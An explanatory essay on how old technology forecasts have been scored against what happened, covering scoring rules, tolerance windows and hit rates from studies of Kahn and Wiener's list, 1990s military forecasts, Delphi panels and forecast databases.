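# Which styles of technology prediction have held up after decades

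## What kinds of technology prediction there are and how they are scored

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines and techniques people will have, how well they will work and when they will arrive. People have done it for more than a century, but it became an organized discipline only after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces the modern practice to *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 survey that a committee under Theodore von Karman wrote for the Army Air Forces. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that began by advising the Air Force, then developed the Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey in several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Companies took up forecasting seriously in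 the 1960s and 1970s.

Many old forecasts named a year that has now passed, such as 1984, 2000 or 2020. Since the 1970s, researchers have compared these forecasts with what happened, a practice called retrospective scoring. They usually report a hit rate, which is the share of scored predictions that were correct under a stated rule. Published hit rates range from 3% to above 80%. Some of that spread reflects differences in forecasters' skill, but a good part comes from the kinds of claims they made and from decisions the scorers made before judging any predictions.

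### Four kinds of claim

A capability prediction is a claim that a technology will be able to do a certain thing. A timeline prediction is a claim about the date by which something will happen. A structural prediction is a claim about how a technology will be organized: whether it will be centralized or distributed, whether one general system or many specialized ones will do the work, or whether few or many will run it. An effect prediction is a claim about how a technology will affect work, habits, wealth or politics.

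The standard definition of technology forecasting covers only some of these kinds of prediction. The National Research Council lists the invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance and rate of diffusion of a useful machine, material or process. That includes capability, date and adoption. It omits how the machine will affect people's working lives and, unless "characteristics" is interpreted very broadly, who will own and run it.

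Forecasters usually combine more than one kind of claim. A hypothetical forecast from 1970, "By 2000 most offices will rent time on a distant central computer and need fewer clerks," contains all four kinds. Suppose that most offices did come to use computers and employ fewer clerks, but that they bought their own machines.

| Kind | Claim inside the sentence | What a scorer would look up | Invented verdict |
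|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A computer can do office work for users far away | Whether any such system worked | Right |
| Timeline | Most offices will use computers by 2000 | Surveys of offices around 2000 | Right |
| Structural | Offices will rent time on a central machine | Who owned the machines | Wrong |
| Effect | Offices will need fewer clerks | Clerks per office, before and after | Right |

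The sentence is wrong if scored as a whole, because one part failed, but it gets 3 out of 4 if each part is scored separately. Both scores are valid. Believing the sentence would have helped someone deciding in 1970 whether to train as a clerk, but someone who invested in a computer-rental business because of it would have lost their money.

The scorer also has to decide what the predicted date applies to. In the table, it applies to office computing in general. If it applies to the renting instead, the timeline part fails as well as the structural part, and the score drops to 2 out of 4.

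A hit rate can change a lot depending on whether predictions with several parts are scored whole or split. If each of four parts has a 75% chance of coming true and the parts are independent, the whole prediction has about a 32% chance. In real predictions the parts tend to be correlated (offices are unlikely to shed clerks if the computers don't work), so the gap is usually smaller. Splitting can also make a claim easier to satisfy. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) split two-part predictions as a rule, and its example was a forecast that there would be more error messages in the future and that they would be more helpful. The first half became "There will be error messages," which leaves out the word "more" and was almost certain to come true.

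The distinction between structure and effect needs the most care, because a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other. "Offices will rent their computing from central providers" is a prediction about structure, which a scorer can check by finding out who owned the machines and where they stood. "Clerks will lose their jobs" is a prediction about effect, which a scorer can check against employment figures. Either prediction can come true without the other. A small computer on every desk might replace more clerks than a rented one, and a central computer might create enough paperwork to keep all the clerks employed.

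Both sorts of claim can be about organizations, which blurs the line between them. "Companies will run on a handful of large computer centers" describes the arrangement of a system. "Employees will work from home" describes how people spend their days, so it is an effect prediction, even though the workforce ends up scattered. "Central computing will drive small firms out of business" contains one claim of each sort, and a scorer who wants to learn anything from it should score them separately.

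### Choosing and rewording the predictions

Old forecasts are scattered through books, reports and newspaper articles, so someone has to extract them into a list, and readers disagree about what belongs on it. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave a language model a newspaper article by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, from which the research group Arb had already taken 14 predictions. The model's count varied from 12 to 17 between runs. In a typical run it found 15, which covered 10 of Arb's 14, and its verdict matched Arb's on 7 of those 10. Spicer had told the model to include only predictions related to technology, and suspects that this is why it missed two of Arb's predictions about society, one on falling fertility and one on policies to discourage births. Limiting a list to "technology" can therefore remove some effect predictions before scoring starts.

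In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) drew 81 statements about weapons and equipment from works of the 1990s. They deliberately left out the same works' predictions about how armies would operate in 2020, although they found much of that material remarkably prescient.

Studies also treat hedged predictions differently, so a sentence scored in one study may be excluded from another. Kott and Perconti removed hedges and conditions. They would score "the technology might possibly be available by 2020 if the research goes well" as "the technology will be available by 2020". Mullins used a written lexicon and excluded predictions with "may", "could" or "perhaps", reasoning that these words mean a 40% to 60% chance and so commit the forecaster to nothing. Mullins counted "likely" and "probably" as "will".

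The published totals don't clearly show how much this matters. Mullins reports dropping only eight of 769 forecasts as impossible to assess. But according to the notes on one source, a 1976 NASA forecast of space technology, most of its predictions never entered the database because they were vague or noncommittal, or came from charts of what was merely possible.

Vague forecasts are hard to score even when the forecaster sounds certain. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, compares precise and imprecise old forecasts. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 can be checked against the actual figure. A 1964 forecast, by contrast, put "a central data storage facility with wide access" in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the internet could satisfy this in different decades, depending on whether wide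 access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

The word "central" is at least as much of a problem. The internet keeps its data on many machines with many owners, so a scorer who treats "central" as part of the claim has good reason to mark the forecast wrong. A scorer who reads it as a capability prediction, about looking things up from far away, will mark it right, and can overlook the structural part without having decided to drop it. Muehlhauser's examples include another vague structural claim, a 1983 forecast that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not account for "a significant number" of farms. Two examples prove little, but fuel use seems easier to quantify than how something is organized.

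A lexicon makes the scorer consistent, but the forecasters may not have used the words as it defines them. In Mullins's lexicon, "soon" means within one to five years, "substantial" growth means more than 30%, and "in the future" is too vague to use.

Mullins also excluded claims of the form "because of X, Y will happen" from the analysis as unverifiable. This rule matters especially for effect predictions, which nearly always have that form, explicitly or implicitly. It is much harder to show that computers reduced the number of clerks than to count the clerks in 2000, and a scorer who only counts them is testing a weaker claim than the forecaster made.

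### What counts as a hit

A scorer must next decide how much has to happen for a forecast to count as correct. Mullins counts a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 as correct, because someone had built one by then, but not a forecast that they would be commonplace by that year. Old forecasts often leave unclear whether the writer meant that a technology would exist or that it would be widely adopted.

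Kott and Perconti scored predictions by whether the technology existed. They counted a statement as entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had built the system and qualified it in tests, put it on sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. They chose this test because armies often wait for a military need before they field a new weapon, so a test of adoption would measure politics as well as technology. This is sensible for deciding which research to fund, which was their interest, but it is a low bar for other purposes. A single working system anywhere in the developed world counts as a hit, even though it does not change how most people work. Predictions about a technology's effects generally depend on adoption, so a high hit rate for existence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

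Kott and Perconti note that even "existence" is ambiguous, since a forecaster may mean a component, a complete system in its users' hands, or what those users will be able to achieve by any means. For example, a laser seeker might work on a test bench years before any army has a laser-guided shell. Kott and Perconti had their assessors assume a complete system, but concede that the assessors may have filled in the details differently.

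Some predictions come out partly right. Suppose, to use Mullins's example, that a forecaster expected solar cells to reach 40% efficiency by 2005 and they reached 36%. The database records this as a partial realization, but the success rate counts each prediction only as a yes or a no. Kott and Perconti gave partial credit, on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") through 0.5 ("half true") to 1. They had in mind cases where a technology does one of the two things the forecaster expected, but not the other because nobody wants it any more.

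Partial credit is fairer to the forecaster, but the hit rate then depends on what counts as a hit. Kott and Perconti's 81 statements had an average score of 0.76. If a hit needs at least half credit, 66 statements qualify, or 81%. If it needs more than half, their counts give 59, or 73%. They also tried a much looser test, whether a statement pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still going on, and 72 statements passed, or 89%. That last figure hardly measures prediction in the ordinary sense, since a field can stay promising for decades without producing what the forecaster predicted.

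The remaining choice is the tolerance window, which is how far from the predicted date an event may fall and still count as a hit. Mullins's study sets the window at 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year, where the horizon is the number of years between making a prediction and the date it is about. Under this 30% rule, a forecast made in 1990 about the year 2000 has a ten-year horizon and a window of three years either way, so it is a hit if the event falls anywhere from 1997 to 2003. A forecast made in 1970 about 2000 has a thirty-year horizon and gets nine years either way, from 1991 to 2009.

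Allowing more error for more distant dates makes them easier to hit by luck, though the allowance seems reasonable. Mullins estimated how well pure guessing would do, assuming an event is equally likely to fall in any of 59 years. A ten-year forecast has a window of 7 calendar years, so a guess has a 12% chance of being right (7/59). A thirty-year forecast has a window of 19 years, which raises the chance to 32% (19/59). Equal hit rates at ten and thirty years would therefore not mean equal skill.

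Averaged over horizons from 1 to 36 years, a guesser's hit rate is 21% under the 30% rule. It is 1.6% with no window and 60% with a window as long as the horizon on each side. A forecaster with a 40% hit rate would therefore be doing far better than guessing with no window, but worse than guessing with the widest one. Muehlhauser does not find this baseline convincing. One weakness is that it assumes every predicted event happens within the 59 years. Many predicted events never happen, so the baseline overstates the guesser's hit rate.

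An event can also come too early. Forecasters in a 1964 RAND study expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984. Soldiers had already had the bazooka since 1942, far outside the window of 1978 to 1990, so the forecast is a miss under the 30% rule. Mullins suspected that this may be a misreading of the forecast, since the forecasters presumably knew about bazookas. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed "in 2020 or earlier", and under that rule the bazooka would be a hit. "By 1984" does include earlier years in ordinary English, but the one-sided rule is a very lenient test of whether someone can date an event.

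### What a hit rate leaves out

Some forecasters doubt that accuracy is the right test. The National Research Council's committee argued that a forecast succeeds if people make better decisions with it than they would have made without it. This view has some merit, because a warning that leads people to avert a danger is useful but gets scored as a miss. But the committee grants that telling a good decision from a bad one also requires hindsight. Nor can anyone observe what would have happened if people had never seen the forecast.

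A hit rate covers only the developments a forecaster thought to mention. It leaves out false negatives, which are developments that happened but that the forecaster did not predict. Suppose a forecaster names 10 developments and 8 of them happen, while 40 developments of similar importance, including those 8, happen in the same period. The hit rate is 80%, but the forecaster predicted only a fifth of what happened. Kott and Perconti did not measure false negatives but call for research on them. False negatives are hard to count because somebody would have to list every development that mattered, preferably without looking at the forecasts first.

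How obvious a prediction was at the time matters just as much. Muehlhauser observes that one can be right very often by saying things like "in 10 years, world population will be larger than 5 billion." A fair comparison would need a poll of educated people from the same year or an extrapolation of the trend at that point, and nobody collected either for most old forecasts. Forecasters also usually didn't give their confidence in numbers, which makes their hit rates hard to judge. Being right half the time is poor for someone who was 90% sure but about what to expect from someone who was 50% sure.

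Arb tried to correct for this afterwards by grading each prediction's difficulty on a five-step scale: already generally known, expert consensus, speculative but on trend, above the trend or oddly detailed, and prescient with no trend to go on. Karnofsky, who commissioned the work, argues in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine* (2022) that a 50% hit rate can be impressive or worthless depending on how difficult the predictions were. The grades are also judgments. Karnofsky disagreed with Arb's decision to move one prediction down to the third step, and predictions that have come true are liable to look more obvious than they did at the time.

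Choosing which forecasters to score introduces selection bias. Out of thousands of people who guess about the future, a few will get something big right by luck and be remembered for it, so scoring famous prophets partly measures luck. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting, on both sides, rest on a few hand-picked successes or failures. Karnofsky tried to avoid this by choosing three science-fiction writers who became famous for entertaining stories, Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and by having Arb score only their nonfiction. The choice was not quite blind, since he had briefly looked up some of their predictions to see whether they were of a relevant kind, but he did not search a longer list of writers for the best or the worst.

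Finally, some predictions can no longer be checked. Some of Mullins's forecasts concern Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, and others give figures for gross national product, a measure no longer in common use. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources the researchers found counted from age 15. Of 761 forecasts clear enough to assess, Mullins's team could verify 435, or 57%, in the time it had. The unverified forecasts are probably more often structural than the verified ones, because statistical offices count people and cars every year, but nobody keeps a comparable series on whether an industry's computing is central or spread out.

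## Expert panels that judged old lists of expected technologies

The simplest way to score old predictions is to take a published list whose date has passed and ask specialists which items came true. When researchers did this, a 1967 American list about the year 2000 scored about 45%, military forecasts from the 1990s about 2020 scored about 76%, and a 1981 Delphi study of mental health care scored about 72%. The 1967 list and the military forecasts mostly predict that a capability will exist by a deadline ("by 2000 there will be X"), so a hit means only that X existed by then, even if it arrived decades early.

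### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn was a nuclear strategist at RAND before co-founding the Hudson Institute, a research center, in 1961. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most famous works of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century."

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds judge the list, each working alone. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, sets out the grades they could give:

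1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that came true
2. "Okay": a good prediction that came true
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen but hasn't
4. "Oops": just wrong
5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight grades for each forecast and counted it as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 of the 100 passed.

This rule is strict enough that one dissenting judge can make a forecast fail. If seven judges give a forecast a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, although seven of the eight think it came true. It would pass if one of those seven had given it a "Bingo" instead. Because that grade is for remarkable predictions, a single dissenter can make an unremarkable forecast fail more easily than a remarkable one.

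The total still seems fairly robust. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, regraded the same 100 forecasts because Albright's figure was so far below the 67% he had found for his own and his colleagues' work. Grading as strictly as he could, he judged that 49% had clearly occurred. Another 25% were close, so counting near misses would raise the total to 74%.

The panel gave its best grades to these four forecasts:

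- cheap, high-capacity communication, locally and worldwide
- pervasive business use of computers
- satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers
- multiple applications for lasers and masers (devices that do with microwaves what lasers do with light)

The four worst predictions were human hibernation for months or years, human hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining and power generation, and an inexpensive ground-based defense against ballistic missiles.

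These forecasts were not equally hard to satisfy. The one about lasers lists eight uses, including cutting, welding and power transmission. Factories everywhere use lasers to cut and weld, but hardly anyone uses them to transmit power, so the judges evidently gave credit for the general idea. Large companies were already using computers in 1967, so "pervasive business use" required an existing practice to spread, whereas nobody had made a human being hibernate for even an hour. Muehlhauser notes that the judges agreed with each other most on plainly worded forecasts, such as the satellite broadcasts, and least on ambiguous ones, such as "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills."

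Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better than 45%. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion arguing for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these estimates. They gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations even odds, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser converts this to probabilities between 17% and 83%, which implies that they put each of the main hundred above 83%. He concludes that they were hugely overconfident, which seems right, although elsewhere in the book they denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. For comparison, he cites a review in which untrained people who were 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions were right 70% to 80% of the time.

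Accuracy varied widely by field around the average of 45%. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about 50% or less in each of Albright's other eight fields: transportation and other infrastructure, human health, materials, aerospace, defense, farming and biotechnology, lifestyle, and the environment.

Albright attributes the gap to trends already visible in 1967. Computing and communication hardware was getting more capable and cheaper every year. More capable hardware allows more complex applications, and cheaper hardware lets more people experiment and learn, which leads to further improvements and keeps the trend going. A forecaster who expected this to continue could work out which applications would become practical, but hibernation had no similar trend to project.

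Some field was bound to score highest, though. If the fields were of equal size, each would hold about 11 forecasts, and a score of 80% would mean about nine hits. If every forecast independently had a 45% chance of coming true, at least one field would reach nine hits about one time in eight. Albright's result is suggestive, but it would be far more convincing if the same pattern appeared in a different list.

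### Military technology for 2020

The 81 military forecasts that Kott and Perconti scored at an average of 0.76 came from five very different sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, papers from an Army study project called Army After Next, a book by the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon, and a war novel by Ralph Peters, who was an Army intelligence officer when he wrote it. O'Hanlon's book contributed the most statements, 33, some of which overlapped with other sources.

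The assessors were ten senior civilian scientists employed by the US Army, all with doctorates and 20 to 30 years of experience. They made 637 assessments, or about eight per statement, and could skip statements outside their expertise. When the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view instead of averaging the scores, and gave special weight to clear published evidence and to the assessors they considered most knowledgeable.

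Their main test for "entirely true" was whether a system had been built and tested, which corresponds to level 8 on the Defense Department's technology readiness scale. Level 9 also requires success in real missions.

Eight assessors graded one forecast, that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Six gave it full marks, one gave 0.7 and one gave zero. For another forecast, that a "combat air platform" would use tilting rotors, six assessors gave half marks and one gave zero. Tilt-rotor aircraft had been carrying American troops for about a decade by the time of the grading, so the assessors were presumably unsure whether a transport counts as a combat platform.

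The paper appeared in July 2018, so the assessors judged forecasts about 2020, and a few Army After Next forecasts about 2025, before those years had arrived. Some statements they marked false may have come true by their date, which would make the published score slightly too low. Claims that something would not exist could have the opposite error, but the list has only a handful of them.

Kott and Perconti sorted the statements into seven categories. The counts below follow from the full list in their appendix.

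| Category | Statements | Average score | An example from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons against targets in sight | 9 | 0.50 | A portable precision weapon that can destroy a tank |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 12 | 0.75 | Precision-guided mortar rounds |
| Protection | 3 | 0.67 | Uniforms that protect against chemical and biological agents |
| Platforms (vehicles and aircraft) | 19 | 0.66 | A vehicle powered by hydrogen fuel cells |
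| Cyber and electronic warfare | 8 | 0.94 | Viruses that destroy distant computers on a network |
| Sensing and information collection | 14 | 0.95 | Radar that can see under jungle canopy |
| Command and control | 16 | 0.81 | A screen that shows a commander every enemy platform |

They then combined the top four rows of the table into a "physical" group of 43 statements and the bottom three into an "informational" group of 38. The physical group averaged 0.65 and the informational group 0.87. (The category averages actually work out at 0.89 for the informational group, but the difference is too small to matter.)

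To test whether the gap could be luck, they turned the scores into hits and misses. With half credit counted as a hit, 30 of 43 physical statements (70%) and 36 of 38 informational ones (95%) succeeded. A chi-squared test gave a probability of 0.0044 for a gap at least this large if both groups had the same underlying success rate. With half credit counted as a miss, the success rates are 63% and 84%, and the probability rises to 0.035.

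Both probabilities are probably too small. The test assumes that the 81 statements are independent, but drones and battlefield networks recur in them, so a forecaster who was right about cheap drones would score several times. Kott and Perconti also describe the gap in the category averages before the grouping they tested, which suggests they may have chosen the grouping after seeing the gap. However, they had Albright's result to guide them, so they weren't searching blindly for any difference.

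Disagreement between the forecasters also lowered the physical score. In one statement, an aerial gunship carries an electromagnetic gun, while in another, no ground or air platform has one. Two statements about lasers conflict in a similar way. At most one statement in each pair can be entirely true, so at least two of the nine statements about weapons against targets in sight had to fall short, however well the forecasters understood the physics. Leaving out both pairs would raise the physical average from 0.65 to between 0.67 and 0.72, which would narrow the gap but leave most of it.

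### Mental health care after thirty years

According to Kott and Perconti's summary, *A case study of long-term Delphi accuracy* (Parente and Anderson-Parente, 2011) revisited 18 scenarios from 1981, each describing a possible development in mental health care. The forecast was that nine would occur and nine would not. In 2011, 13 of the 18 forecasts (72%) turned out to be right.

Eighteen cases are too few to estimate a hit rate precisely. If they were a random sample of such forecasts, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples) would run from about 49% to 88%. That range includes both the hit rate of Albright's computing forecasts and the 50% expected from coin tosses. Tossing a coin for each scenario would give 13 or more correct answers about 5% of the time, so the panel probably did better than chance.

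Coin flipping is also a weak baseline. Predicting that none of the 18 developments would happen would have scored 14 and beaten the panel if all five of the panel's errors were events it expected that never happened. The same prediction would have scored only 4 if all five were events the panel had ruled out. Kott and Perconti don't report how the errors divided.

A later study suggests that such panels expect too much to happen. In *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, Finley and Parente (2019) checked 31 scenarios about therapy that helps people recover mental abilities, for instance after a brain injury. Parente had polled 50 licensed professionals on these scenarios in 1987. About 80% of their forecasts about whether an event would occur were right, and the errors leaned significantly towards events that they expected but that did not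 occur. The dates were accurate to within one to five years. Some of the evidence came from national databases, but for the timing Finley and Parente relied on 12 other professionals, most of whom had been in practice at the time of the poll. They had to recall when changes had reached their field up to 30 years earlier, and Parente was checking his own poll, so the dates deserve less trust than the 80% figure.

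*Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reported less encouraging results. Researchers asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. After only eight years, the forecasts looked over-optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### Was information technology really easier to foresee?

Albright's panel and Kott and Perconti's assessors both found that forecasts about information technology did best. The field may be more predictable, but forecasters may also have made easier claims about it, or the judges may have been more generous. Neither study was designed to separate these explanations. More generally, Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, which covers these studies, says that very little research on forecasting allows confident conclusions about why some forecasts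 were more accurate than others.

Albright's explanation has some support outside computing. Finnish specialists in a Delphi study between 2009 and 2011 predicted their country's drug situation in 2020. *Delphi method applicability in drug foresight* (Lintonen, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2024) compared their predictions with the record. The specialists seem to have found it easier to foresee that existing trends would continue, such as rising drug use and growing public approval of it, than which kinds of drug would gain or lose popularity. For example, they expected new synthetic drugs to spread, but these drugs hadn't spread by 2018. Their structural predictions were mixed. They rightly expected more units combining mental health and addiction care, but wrongly expected municipal primary care to provide almost all drug treatment. The panel was small, with at most 19 people in any round.

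If steady trends make forecasting easy, a field that has stopped advancing should also be easy to forecast. *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon, 2018) gives an example from the 1990s, when some enthusiasts claimed that new sensors would make the oceans "transparent" and so expose submarines. O'Hanlon doubted it, because electromagnetic radiation penetrates at most 100 to 200 meters of water and sonar seemed to be a mature technology. Finding submarines is still hard. His successful forecast about sensing relied on a physical limit and a flat trend rather than on falling computer prices.

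O'Hanlon's retrospective also offers a rough test of whether easier claims explain the gap. In his 2000 book, which Kott and Perconti also used, he graded 29 military technologies by how much he expected them to advance by 2020. "Moderate" meant an improvement of up to a couple of tens of percent, "high" meant perhaps 50% to 100%, and "revolutionary" meant that the technology would do important battlefield tasks that it could not yet do at all. In 2018 he reviewed his own grades, keeping 19 and revising ten.

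His grades for the pace of change were no more accurate for information technologies than for the rest. They held up for 6 of 11 sensor, computer and communications technologies, and for 13 of the other 18, which included engines, armor, missiles and lasers. He rightly called computer hardware and software revolutionary, but he overrated radio and laser communications and chemical and biological sensors, and underrated radar. The numbers are small and he was judging his own forecasts, so this can't show that information technology is harder to forecast. It does suggest that the advantage Kott and Perconti found depends partly on asking whether a technology will exist rather than how fast it will improve.

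It also shows that a forecaster can score well largely by being cautious. All eight of O'Hanlon's "high" grades needed revision, because seven of the technologies advanced only moderately and the eighth, robotics, turned out to be revolutionary. Predicting "moderate" for all 29 technologies would have matched 24 of his 2018 grades, five more than his own predictions did, but it would have missed computers and robotics, which changed the most.

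O'Hanlon considers the vulnerability of military computers to attack perhaps the most consequential development of the period, and admits that he did not adequately anticipate it. This is a false negative, so it does not lower his score in Kott and Perconti's assessment. He found it hardest to foresee how several technologies would combine and how military organizations would respond to them. Studies that score technologies one at a time mostly don't test either kind of prediction.

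Some of the informational claims in Kott and Perconti's list were easy. One was that multispectral sensors, which record several bands of light at once, would be available, though NASA had put one in orbit on its first Landsat satellite in 1972. Another was that satellites and aircraft such as JSTARS, an American radar plane, would track enemy forces, which JSTARS had already done in the 1991 Gulf War. A third was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. But some of the physical claims were easy too, including a stealthy cruise missile, which the US Air Force had by the early 1990s. To tell how much of the gap comes from easy claims, someone would have to compare each of the 81 statements with what existed when its forecaster wrote.

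The claims also leave out most of the numbers. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, points out that the forecasts concerned qualitative features. The forecast that tank munitions will be laser-guided, for example, doesn't give their range or how much armor they can penetrate. This vagueness may help informational forecasts more than physical ones, because many informational forecasts describe a function, such as seeing at night or sharing a map, that engineers can provide in several ways. The physical forecasts include more demands on weight, bulk and power. One describes a crewed combat vehicle that an airframe would lift and carry more than 1,500 kilometers at up to 200 kilometers an hour.

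The boundary between the groups is also unclear. Four of the eight statements under cyber and electronic warfare concern devices that attack electronics or communications with radio waves, microwaves or electromagnetic pulses, which are physical effects by any ordinary standard. The category lost only about half a point in total, so these four must have scored at least 3.5 out of 4. Moving them to the physical group would hardly change the two averages, but their success counts against the idea that forecasters do badly whenever a technology has to act on the physical world.

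Lenient judging is harder to test. It could explain the gap between fields only if the judges were more generous about information technology than about other fields, because equal generosity would raise all the scores. Hines regraded Kahn and Wiener's list and reached a similar total, but he gives no scores by field. In Kott and Perconti's study, the assessors chose the statements they felt competent to judge, so different people may have graded the statements about radars and those about tanks. Specialists might be lenient about their own field, or they might be stricter because they know its failures better.

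Other collections of forecasts make it less likely that the gap is just a product of these two panels. In 1976 George Wise sorted a large number of old forecasts into 18 areas of technology. According to the textbook section *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, the share that came true ranged from 18% of 22 forecasts about housing to 78% in the best area. This large difference between fields could come from the technology itself or from what people chose to predict about it.

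The best evidence that forecasts about computers and robotics have a real advantage comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013). Fye and colleagues required events to happen close to the forecast date, which made hit rates much lower, but forecasts about computers and robotics were still more accurate than the others. Easy wording can't be the whole explanation, because such a rule gives little help to a claim that something will merely exist one day. Their data did not explain the difference, though, and of the nine forecast attributes they tested, only the forecasting method and the horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy.

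## Databases that checked forecasts against the dates they gave

Albright's panel and Kott and Perconti's assessors mostly asked whether a technology had arrived by a deadline. Stricter studies count a forecast as correct only if the event happened near the predicted date. The Tauri Group, an American consulting firm later called Bryce Space and Technology, ran the main ones. The hit rates in these studies were much lower, at 38% to 39% for technology forecasts up to ten years ahead, 14% for longer-range ones, and 35% for a later collection that also covered population, energy and the economy.

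### Forecasts collected for the Pentagon

In 2011 the firm built a database of technology forecasts for the US Defense Department, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. Analysts took forecasts from published documents, looked for evidence of whether and when each predicted event had happened, and recorded nine attributes for each, including the forecast's method, its horizon and the maturity of the technology. Fye and colleagues published the results in 2013. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the first project had 310 verified forecasts, and an extension that Carie Mullins reported in 2012 had 1,055. The extension started with 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, so fewer than half were judged right or wrong.

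Forecasts that looked more than ten years ahead were much less accurate. According to Kott and Perconti's summary of the 2013 paper, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those for 11 years or more. Fye and colleagues had removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so the 14% covers only forecasts 11 to 20 years ahead.

The long forecasts did worse even though the 30% rule gives them a wider window. Mullins's formula puts the average hit rate from guessing at about 5% for horizons of one to five years, 10% for six to ten and 17% for 11 to 20. By that measure, the shortest forecasts did about eight times as well as guessing, and the longest did no better. The comparison is rough because Mullins fitted the formula to a different set of forecasts.

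Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, produced more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones. But New Space Economy reports that in the 2012 extension, the recorded attributes did not predict which forecasts would succeed.

### Long-range forecasts from sixteen documents

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, commissioned Mullins's 2018 study to find out whether these results held for forecasts looking ten or more years ahead, in technology and other fields. Muehlhauser, who worked there, chose the documents. He required forecasts of something at least somewhat different from the present, whose authors were trying to say which events were more likely. He also preferred documents with substantial analysis and some sign that the authors knew how hard the task was. The hit rates therefore describe careful institutional forecasting, not futurism in general. The documents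 include *The Limits to Growth* (1972), two NASA studies and United Nations projections of city populations.

Mullins's team checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents and counted 152 (35%) as hits. The table shows the five methods with enough forecasts to compare.

| Method | Hits | Hit rate | Where the forecasts came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends: extending measured series | 38 of 80 | 48% | Three documents, from NASA and the United Nations |
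| Qualitative trends: extending trends by judgment | 15 of 37 | 41% | One NASA document |
| Models: calculating linked quantities together | 41 of 109 | 38% | Five documents |
| Scenarios: working through possible futures | 40 of 133 | 30% | Mostly two books, from 1967 and 1979 |
| Expert sourcing: asking specialists | 10 of 61 | 16% | Almost entirely one RAND study |

Quantitative trends did significantly better than scenarios and expert sourcing, but not significantly better than models or qualitative trends. The significance tests treat each forecast as a separate trial of its method, although a method's forecasts often come mostly from one or two documents. The three documents that used quantitative trends had hit rates of 68%, 43% and 20%. Without the best of them, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, quantitative trends would have scored 19 of 52, or 37%, about the same as models.

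That NASA document calls for caution because NASA builds and runs much of what it was forecasting, so some of its correct forecasts may reflect NASA carrying out its own plans. The scorers also had to use judgment more often, recording "moderate interpretation" for 79% of the document's forecasts, compared with 37% across the whole study.

The 16% for experts has an even narrower base, since 60 of the 61 forecasts come from *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote for RAND in 1964. It was an early Delphi study, and half of its respondents had no connection with RAND. The respondents expected reliable weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases in 2000, and an advance from menial robots to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by the same year. About a quarter of the expert forecasts were for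 more than 35 years ahead, and all of those failed. About 22% of the rest succeeded.

The figure therefore describes one ambitious panel and provides little evidence about experts in general. Mullins cites older studies in which quantitative methods beat expert judgment, but several concern markets, company earnings or patients. One of those studies found that accuracy fell when experts adjusted quantitative forecasts, which would be a more direct warning if it also held for technology.

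Mullins concludes that every method is more accurate than an "uninformed guess," the baseline of 21%. The statistical test doesn't support this for experts. It was a test of whether a method was significantly worse than guessing. Experts, at 17% after the removal of outliers, were not significantly worse, but this doesn't show that they were better. An appendix that includes the outliers gives a p-value of 0.04, which would make experts significantly worse than guessing, but the counts beside it (9 hits in 61) give a p-value of about 0.15.

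Hit rates varied less by subject, except in economics. They were 41% for demographics, 40% for natural resources, 37% for technology, 31% for energy and about 30% for the environment, but only 17 of 91 economic forecasts (under 19%) succeeded. Economies may be harder to forecast, though method again confounds the comparison, since 53% of the economic forecasts came from scenarios and only 10% from quantitative methods.

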